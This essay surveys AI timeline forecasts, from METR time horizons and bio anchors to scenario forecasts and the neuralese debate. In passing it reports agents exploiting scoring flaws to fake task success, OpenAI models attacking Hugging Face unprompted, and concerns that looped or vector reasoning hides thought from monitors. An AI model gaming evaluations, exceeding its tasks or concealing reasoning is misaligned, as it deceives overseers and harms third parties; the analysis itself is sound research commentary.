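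A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR replies that the 80 percent horizon grows at nearly the same rate, and that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Metavert notes that if the two trends are parallel, the gap between them is not closing. It also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had exploited flaws in the scoring.

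A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so the growth in their horizons probably exaggerates their progress in those years. The small rise in difficulty can't explain the fast growth since then, because the models were already past that range.

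It is harder to predict whether the trend will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it sees no slowdown that would justify an S-curve. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good fit can't show that the limit is far away. The trend continued after developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models, but it hasn't been tested by a switch from language models to another kind of system. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, but this prediction depends on training methods, which the curve doesn't include.

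### The Automated Coder

Forecasters still have to connect a horizon in hours to something people care about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't depend on how the system is built.

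The group's model originally extended METR's horizons until they reached this milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) called this method serviceable but very weak. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen. The group now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

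Their simplest version has three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2x, a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the speedup minus one. They subtract one because a speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The speedup minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, the speedup reaches the threshold about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028.

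The table changes one input at a time:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speedup 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present speedup 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Threshold 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

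The threshold matters least, which helps because nobody has yet seen an Automated Coder. Estimates of the present speedup are far apart, even though it should be the easiest input to measure. An earlier METR study found a speedup of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026.

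The doubling time depends heavily on the same surveys. Reported speedups rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the speedup minus one rose from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, which would be one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues. But the 1.25x figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x figure is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different statistics for different groups.

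Experiments can avoid the bias of self-reports. In a pilot by two METR researchers, participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and each worked with one of two AI models, assigned at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8x. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a task with a clear score. Nobody in the comparison worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't supply the model's first input.

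The full model simulates how automation speeds up later research, and forecasters can set it to use coding speedups, time horizons or company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. All three use the same model, though, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Eli Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before he set his own inputs.

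Their final forecasts also include judgments about what the model leaves out, and assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

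So three people who share a model, a definition and most of their evidence have medians more than two years apart. Their forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast again. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on November 5. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index of test results, up from about 15. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9x (95 percent confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) and guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80 percent of the extra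 speed came from AI itself.

Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their August model had given a less than 4 percent chance of such an acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

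They then forecast a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

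Several simple extrapolations support the new date. Extending the recent growth in AI "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median arrival in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, because the acceleration was then less sudden.

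The last method deserves less weight than the others. If an event happens that had a probability below 4 percent in a model, the model may have the wrong structure, so the few simulations that fit November may be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions about it.

The acceleration itself is also uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions, and METR admits that its 80 percent is a guess. METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report redacts the supporting evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the central finding despite the redactions, partly because it matches what OpenAI and Anthropic say about themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically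 accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires roughly doubling the earlier pace. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

### Capability forecasts against events

Forecasts of the time horizon trend have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so that scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later. When a quantity doubles every four or five months, a forecast of its level can be wrong by a large factor and still be only months off on the date.

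*I underestimated AI capabilities again* made a more cautious forecast for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but because growth might have sped up, the post gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Soon afterward, Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, with most of the year still to go. The forecast was probably too low, but it may never be scored properly, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours.

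Other forecasts concern a single achievement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81 percent, and another quarter gave at most 30 percent. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later found a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released the proof on November 20, 2026, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

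The event is modest evidence, from one question, in favor of the optimistic quarter over the pessimistic quarter, by a ratio of at least 0.81 to 0.30, or 2.7 to 1. The timing was more surprising than the result. If the probability had been the same in every year through 2040, a forecast of 81 percent would imply about a 10 percent chance in 2026, the first year, and a forecast of 30 percent about a 2 percent chance. Most experts presumably expected the chance to grow over time, so their figures for 2026 would be even lower. A forecaster can be right about a capability without knowing what system will achieve it, and still be wrong about the date by more than a decade.

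Mathematics also suits this kind of progress, since a computer can check a proof. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have argued that extrapolating from what AI can do now overlooks the abilities it does not yet have. A benchmark is most useful for forecasting when models get some of it right, because forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of completing some task, and its odds of success double every five months. Its chance of success would reach 50 percent in about four years. If researchers ran it 100 times today, they would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes, which is also what they would see if the agent's design made the task impossible.

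There are signs of such gaps in present models. METR found that Mythos 5 completed some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had completed, but made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research problem. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, suspects that weaknesses in AI systems' judgment and alignment could hold back the Automated Coder even if their technical skill keeps growing. A curve of coding speed can't show whether this will happen. To predict that, a forecaster needs some theory of what present systems lack and what it would take to supply it. She could base the theory on the structure of neural networks or on a comparison with the human brain.

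## Forecasts that assume a design

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast, based on the human brain, of when transformative AI ("TAI") would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) became one of the best-known forecasts of its time. It defined TAI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by raising economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. This definition doesn't specify a design, but to get a date, Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train one particular kind of system, a very large neural network.

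### From the brain to a training run

Cotra began by estimating how much computation the brain does. It has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. The hard part is deciding how many arithmetic operations would reproduce the effect of one signal. In a report for the same foundation (now called Coefficient Giving), Joe Carlsmith gave a best guess of about 10^15 FLOP per second for one type of brain model, but warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

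Cotra also used 10^15 FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's computation. She multiplied it by ten because she expected human designs to be less efficient than the brain, so her transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

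Next she estimated the model's size. In the neural networks of 2020, the number of parameters rose roughly in step with the amount of calculation. Applying the same ratio to a network that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. The compute needed to train it is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from. Cotra used existing machine learning results to estimate K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

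H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model must run before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It can be as short as one word for a model that predicts text, and might be years for one that has to learn a profession. METR's time horizon is a different quantity, which describes a finished system.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and GPT-3 was still much less useful than a person after the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. Natural selection may have taken whole generations to test whether one brain learned better than another, and training might need similarly long trials. But several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training computation, which would make H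 very short.

She ended up with six "anchors", each a different guess at the compute required with 2020 algorithms:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
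| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. That was about ten times the computation DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000, mainly because AI systems need far more data than children do. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built the system already, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a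 time, each with roughly the computing power of a tiny worm (10^4 FLOP per second).

The genome anchor assumes that evolution tuned a compact set of instructions, about 750 million bytes, rather than every connection in the brain. Cotra doubted this because she calculated that, if it were right, researchers could have spent a little over $2 million to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do, and nobody had managed it.

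### From compute to a date

The second half of the forecast concerns what developers can afford. Epoch AI summarizes Cotra's assumptions in a 2022 guide to the report:

- Algorithms: the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Hardware: the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending: after 2025, the cost of the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

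A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. Suppose that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025, that algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, and that the US economy grows by 3 percent a year. Then in 2044:

- A dollar buys 10^17 × 2^(24/2.5), or about 7.8 × 10^19 FLOP.
- Spending has reached its ceiling, 1 percent of a $43 trillion economy, or $430 billion.
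- That money buys about 3.3 × 10^31 FLOP.
- Better algorithms make each FLOP worth about 780 of those in 2020, for a total of 2.6 × 10^34.

The anchor's median is 3 × 10^34, so developers can afford it later that year.

Cotra used a range of possible values for each anchor's requirement. For each year, she calculated the share of possible requirements that developers could meet. The model gave a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The probability reached 50 percent in 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

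The date in the simplified calculation moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Short horizon | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 2058 |
| Brain does a tenth as much computation | 2039 |
| Brain does ten times as much | 2051 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2032 |

A tenfold change in the brain estimate changes the training requirement about 63-fold, because a bigger model also has more parameters and so needs more data. The long-horizon date is probably too early, since the calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress.

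Several of these inputs are guesses about the form AGI will take. The three neural network anchors, which carry 65 percent of the weight, assume a single network somewhat larger than the brain, with about as much calculation per parameter as the networks of 2020 and a similar need for data. Other designs don't fit these assumptions. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did a huge amount of calculation with few adjustable parameters. A "mixture of experts" network uses only a fraction of its parameters at each step. The lifetime and evolution anchors leave the size of the model open, but they still assume something about how efficiently training turns computation into ability.

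### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of superintelligent AI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing power. The brain is one product of evolution, so the computing power it needs is weak evidence of what a different design would need. He points out that brains also run on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers first get 20 watts of power.

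His main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it around 2010. They did in 2008. He also expected human-level AI at about that time, but it didn't arrive. Moravec had no reason to include a huge amount of compute for training, because the AI programs he knew mostly ran without it. Even in 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting all the compute into one.

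Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a task at regular intervals, but Yudkowsky didn't think a steady rate could represent algorithmic progress. He calculated that her rate implied programmers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could not yet train deep networks well. Some discoveries make a task possible for the first time, and a steady rate doesn't account for them. Cotra had distinguished such breakthroughs from gradual progress, though she admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

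Yudkowsky also claimed that the calculation provides almost no evidence about the date, and that 2050 was too late because researchers would first find methods that needed less computation. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and he concedes in the essay that it comes from his own view of AI.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of the criticism. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, writes that Cotra's method "acts as if" developers will build AI in a particular way, and that they almost certainly won't. He still found it useful for setting rough limits. If a brute-force method would work, then once it is affordable somebody can use it, or use something cheaper. In symbols, for any year y:

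P(transformative AI by y) ≥ P(the brute-force method works and someone carries it out by y)

To use this inequality, a forecaster only has to know one design that would be good enough, which is much easier than knowing which design developers will end up using. This largely answers the objection that future AI will use computation differently.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree about whether the known design would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style model, however large, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky thinks something close to that architecture probably would work, given enough compute and a few decades of improvements. Cotra's forecast depends heavily on who is right. She gave a 90 percent chance that one of her anchors would be enough. Someone who agreed with the rest of her model but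 put that chance at 30 percent would get about a 17 percent chance by 2052 instead of 50 percent.

Training also takes researchers, data and suitable tasks, as well as enough money for the compute. Cotra expected such obstacles to make her model too optimistic about the near future, and new methods to make it too pessimistic about the distant future. She treated its result as a rough central estimate, which was a less cautious use of the model than Karnofsky's. His probabilities were at least 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

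Yudkowsky had also mocked the forecast for fitting "Platt's law", an old joke that AI is always thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median estimate was forty years away, and that others who had read the report expected transformative AI within fifteen. He thought Moravec's forecast would look impressive for one made in 1988 if transformative AI arrived within a few decades of the date Moravec gave.

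### The forecast after 2020

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The next year Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) describes a later check in which John Crox compared both models with Epoch AI's data. Both models had effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, growing about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved to 2030.

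Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers can't directly optimize for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. In the simplified calculation, keeping the 16 months would have moved the date from 2044 to 2039. Algorithmic efficiency actually improved about threefold a year. Progress in image recognition may have been slower because the task was easy and had few improvements left to find. With the threefold rate from 2020 and 10.7-fold growth in effective compute after 2025, the same anchor gives 2030.

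Alexander sees this as good news for Cotra's method, since correcting a couple of inputs produces a date close to what many forecasters now expect. He also notes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared by early 2026, which supports Cotra's choice of neural networks. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't test the date, and Crox had five years of data that Cotra lacked. Cotra's biggest mistake was about the growth of knowledge, the factor that Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to plot. He was right that it would make the forecast wrong, although the improvement turned out to be easier to measure than he expected.

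Other forecasts based on compute have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of such models now fall in the 2030s.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 researchers at Epoch AI proposed the "Direct Approach", a forecasting method that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing nobody could tell from a person's, even over the length of a scientific paper. Such a model could presumably also do the thinking that goes into a paper.

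The calculation uses scaling laws. A language model's loss can't fall to zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Let δ be the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, measured with natural logarithms. An ideal judge who reads human text and compares the two explanations for it gains δ units of evidence per token on average. To reach odds of R to 1, the judge needs about

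ln(R) / δ tokens

With δ at 0.01, an ideal judge needs about 460 tokens, or roughly a page, to reach odds of 100 to 1. For the model to pass as human over ten pages, δ must fall to 0.001. If δ shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute and the exponent is illustrative, this tenfold reduction takes 10^(1/0.15), or almost 5 million, times as much compute. Real judges are less perceptive than ideal ones, so the researchers lowered the requirement. They also treated the result as an upper limit on the compute needed, because a system may be able to do a job without being able to imitate the people who do it.

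This method removes the need to guess the brain's computing power or Cotra's horizon length, but the forecaster must assume that the scaling law for present language models will continue far beyond the tested range. The method also measures only how well a model predicts human text, but reinforcement learning can make a model better at scientific work while making its writing easier to tell from a scientist's.

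## How forecasts of form have fared

Cotra needed only one design that would be good enough, whether or not anyone ended up using it. Other forecasters have tried to name the design that developers would actually choose. A forecast of this kind deserves credit only under three conditions:

- The forecaster published it before the leading systems had the design.
- It was specific enough to be wrong. "AI will learn from data" leaves almost everything open.
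- It had a serious rival, meaning that well-informed people at the time expected something else.

The last condition keeps easy forecasts from counting as evidence of skill. If one forecaster gives a design a 60 percent chance of success and her rivals give it 20 percent, its success favors her view of AI over theirs by 3 to 1. If they had all given it 95 percent, its success would not favor any of their views.

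People disagree about whether AGI exists yet, so the closest available test of a forecast about its form is to compare it with the design of the most general AI systems of late 2026. A forecast that fails this test could still turn out to be right about AGI.

### Copying a brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. To make one, engineers would slice a preserved brain, scan the slices under microscopes, use software to turn the images into a model of the brain's neurons and connections, and run the model on a large computer. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers would have to understand how the brain's small parts work but would not need a theory of intelligence, because they would copy how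 the parts are connected.

Nobody knew how much detail a copy would need, so they estimated the computing power for several levels. They also projected when a $1 million computer would be fast enough:

| Level of detail | FLOP per second | Projected year |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Chemistry of each neuron's metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 |

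"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) concluded that if modelling the brain's electrical activity in detail was enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulations of simple mammals a decade or two earlier.

Progress has been slower than the table implies. The first officially ranked supercomputer to do 10^18 operations per second, Frontier, appeared in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Scanning is even further behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Emulation also takes much more than a wiring diagram. Scientists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still have no simulation that does everything the worm does.

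Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for whole brain emulation was early and specific, and it had rivals. They argued only that emulation was feasible, not that it would arrive before other kinds of AI, and their date is still more than twenty years away. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* rests on a stronger forecast, that emulations would be the first human-level AI. That forecast has done badly, since language models have come much closer to human level than emulations have, without copying anyone's brain.

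### Many services or one agent

Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, addressed a different layer of form, whether advanced AI would be one system or many. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had popularized a picture in which a single program improves its own design until it far exceeds human ability, and then pursues its own goals. Drexler instead expected "comprehensive AI services". Companies would build many AI systems, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources, and one job would be developing new services. General intelligence would be a property of the whole collection.

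His main argument was that AI research consists of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code and running tests. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each success speeds up the others, so AI can improve AI without any program rewriting itself. He also pointed out that customers usually want a particular job done. An agent with open-ended goals would be just one more product, and people could decide not to build it.

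Much of Drexler's forecast has held up. AI companies sell their models' work by the request, and the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic came from AI helping with the company's ordinary research. But Drexler expected developers to cover the range of human work with many specialized systems, whereas a few general models now write code, translate and answer legal questions. Training one network on a huge variety of text worked better for most of these skills than training a separate network for each.

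Companies have also built agents with a lot of freedom to act. The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this in 2016, arguing that an AI that can act for itself will be more useful than one that only answers questions. Such agents sometimes go beyond their assigned tasks. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, mentions an incident in July in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own.

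Drexler's forecast was partly right. It is hard to score more exactly because a single general model that performs many bounded services fits parts of both his description and his rivals'.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it as a history of the following five years, working out what would probably happen each year if the story so far were true. He expected developers to keep enlarging transformers and to train them on images as well as text. Programmers would link many model calls together to do longer tasks, in arrangements he called bureaucracies. Later, developers would use reinforcement learning to train these bureaucracies to act as agents.

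Kokotajlo's forecast had serious rivals. That same year, David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argued in "Reward Is Enough" that general intelligence could emerge from an agent that learns to maximize reward in a rich environment. Gary Marcus expected language models to stall unless developers added symbolic reasoning. Kokotajlo was also more specific than Christiano had been about prosaic AGI, because he named an architecture and an order of events.

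Kokotajlo was right about the architecture, and about reinforcement learning coming after pretraining. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's best model at the end of 2023. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he had by then worked with Kokotajlo on a second scenario, but the main points are easy to check.

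Kokotajlo got some details wrong. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in 2022. The AI company Apolo credits him with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. That is generous, because the bureaucracies he described divided the work among many calls to a model, while today's reasoning models do many of the steps in one long stretch of text.

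This is the clearest success among forecasts of form, and it covered about five years. Transformers, linked prompts and reinforcement learning for language models already existed in 2021, so he only had to predict which of them developers would combine and scale up.

### Pace and design in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They predicted both how fast AI would improve and how developers would build it, so the two forecasts can be compared directly. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. They were much less sure about 2027, when AI would be speeding up its own development, and thought progress that year might be about five times faster or slower than they described.

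Progress has been somewhat slower than AI 2027 predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the predicted rate. The graders averaged by category so that compute, with 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gave 75 percent. In August Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise and got 70 to 90 percent. At those rates, events that the scenario places in March 2027 would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028.

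Using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. This is compatible with the August result, since AI can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still speed up research sooner. The calculation depends on METR's rough guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

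The guesses about design are harder to grade, and most are not due yet. (A vector here is a long list of numbers.)

| Guess | Date in the scenario | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain updates its model's parameters every day and never finishes training it | January 2027 | Companies release new versions more often, some probably from the same base model |
| Models reason in vectors instead of words | March 2027 | OpenAI's Astra repeats some of its internal steps but still reasons partly in text |
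| Long-term memory consists of vectors instead of text | March 2027 | Companies disclose too little to tell |
| Models learn to imitate their own slower, more expensive reasoning, even on tasks without a clear right answer | March 2027 | The method already worked for mathematics and code in 2025; other tasks are less clear |

Reasoning in vectors is the most distinctive of these. When a language model works through a long problem, its last layers can pass results back to its first layers only through the tokens it writes. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). The vector the model chose that token from might contain 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. If developers fed the vector itself back to the early layers, the model could continue a complicated thought without writing it down. Kokotajlo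 and his co-authors call this "neuralese" because people could not easily read it.

The forecasters also explained why leading companies were not yet using neuralese. When developers train a model on existing text, they already know every word, so the chips can process a whole passage at once. With neuralese, each step needs the vector from the step before, so the chips have to work through the passage one token at a time. The forecasters expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027 because techniques would improve and developers would devote a larger share of training to its later stages. Researchers at Meta had already published a working version of neuralese in 2024.

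The forecast had a rival, too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* expected language models to go on reasoning in text.

In September 2026, just before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that the model used a new technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The technique passes a token's numbers through some of the same layers more than once. This lets the model think more before it writes each token, without needing more parameters. Safety researchers were alarmed because companies read their models' written reasoning to catch misbehavior. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

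Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is the number of calculation steps a model can do in sequence before it has to output text. If GPT-4's depth were 100 (an invented figure), Astra's would be at most 200. A model of GPT-4's depth that fed its vectors back into itself a thousand times would do 100,000 steps without outputting any text.

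It isn't clear that looping made GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning is harder to monitor, but in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka sees no evidence that the architecture is the cause. He thinks Astra writes less mainly because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. He traces looped transformers back to 2018, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese version of his article.

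The forecasters were right that a leading company would move toward recurrence. It did so six months before the date in the scenario, but it has not gone nearly as far as they described. They also named several alternatives, including artificial languages, English that hides messages, and honest English, without giving a probability for any of them. That was candid, but almost any outcome would match one of the possibilities they named.

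So far, the rival forecast is closer to the facts on this question. But the same post expected people to broadly acknowledge by the end of 2027 that language models were reaching a plateau, and the evidence from Anthropic points the other way, so accuracy about pace has not come with accuracy about design.

### The transformer wager

In 2022 the machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet, staking shares in the companies they worked for. Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, and Rush bet that it would not. *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that follows the bet, quotes the proposition.

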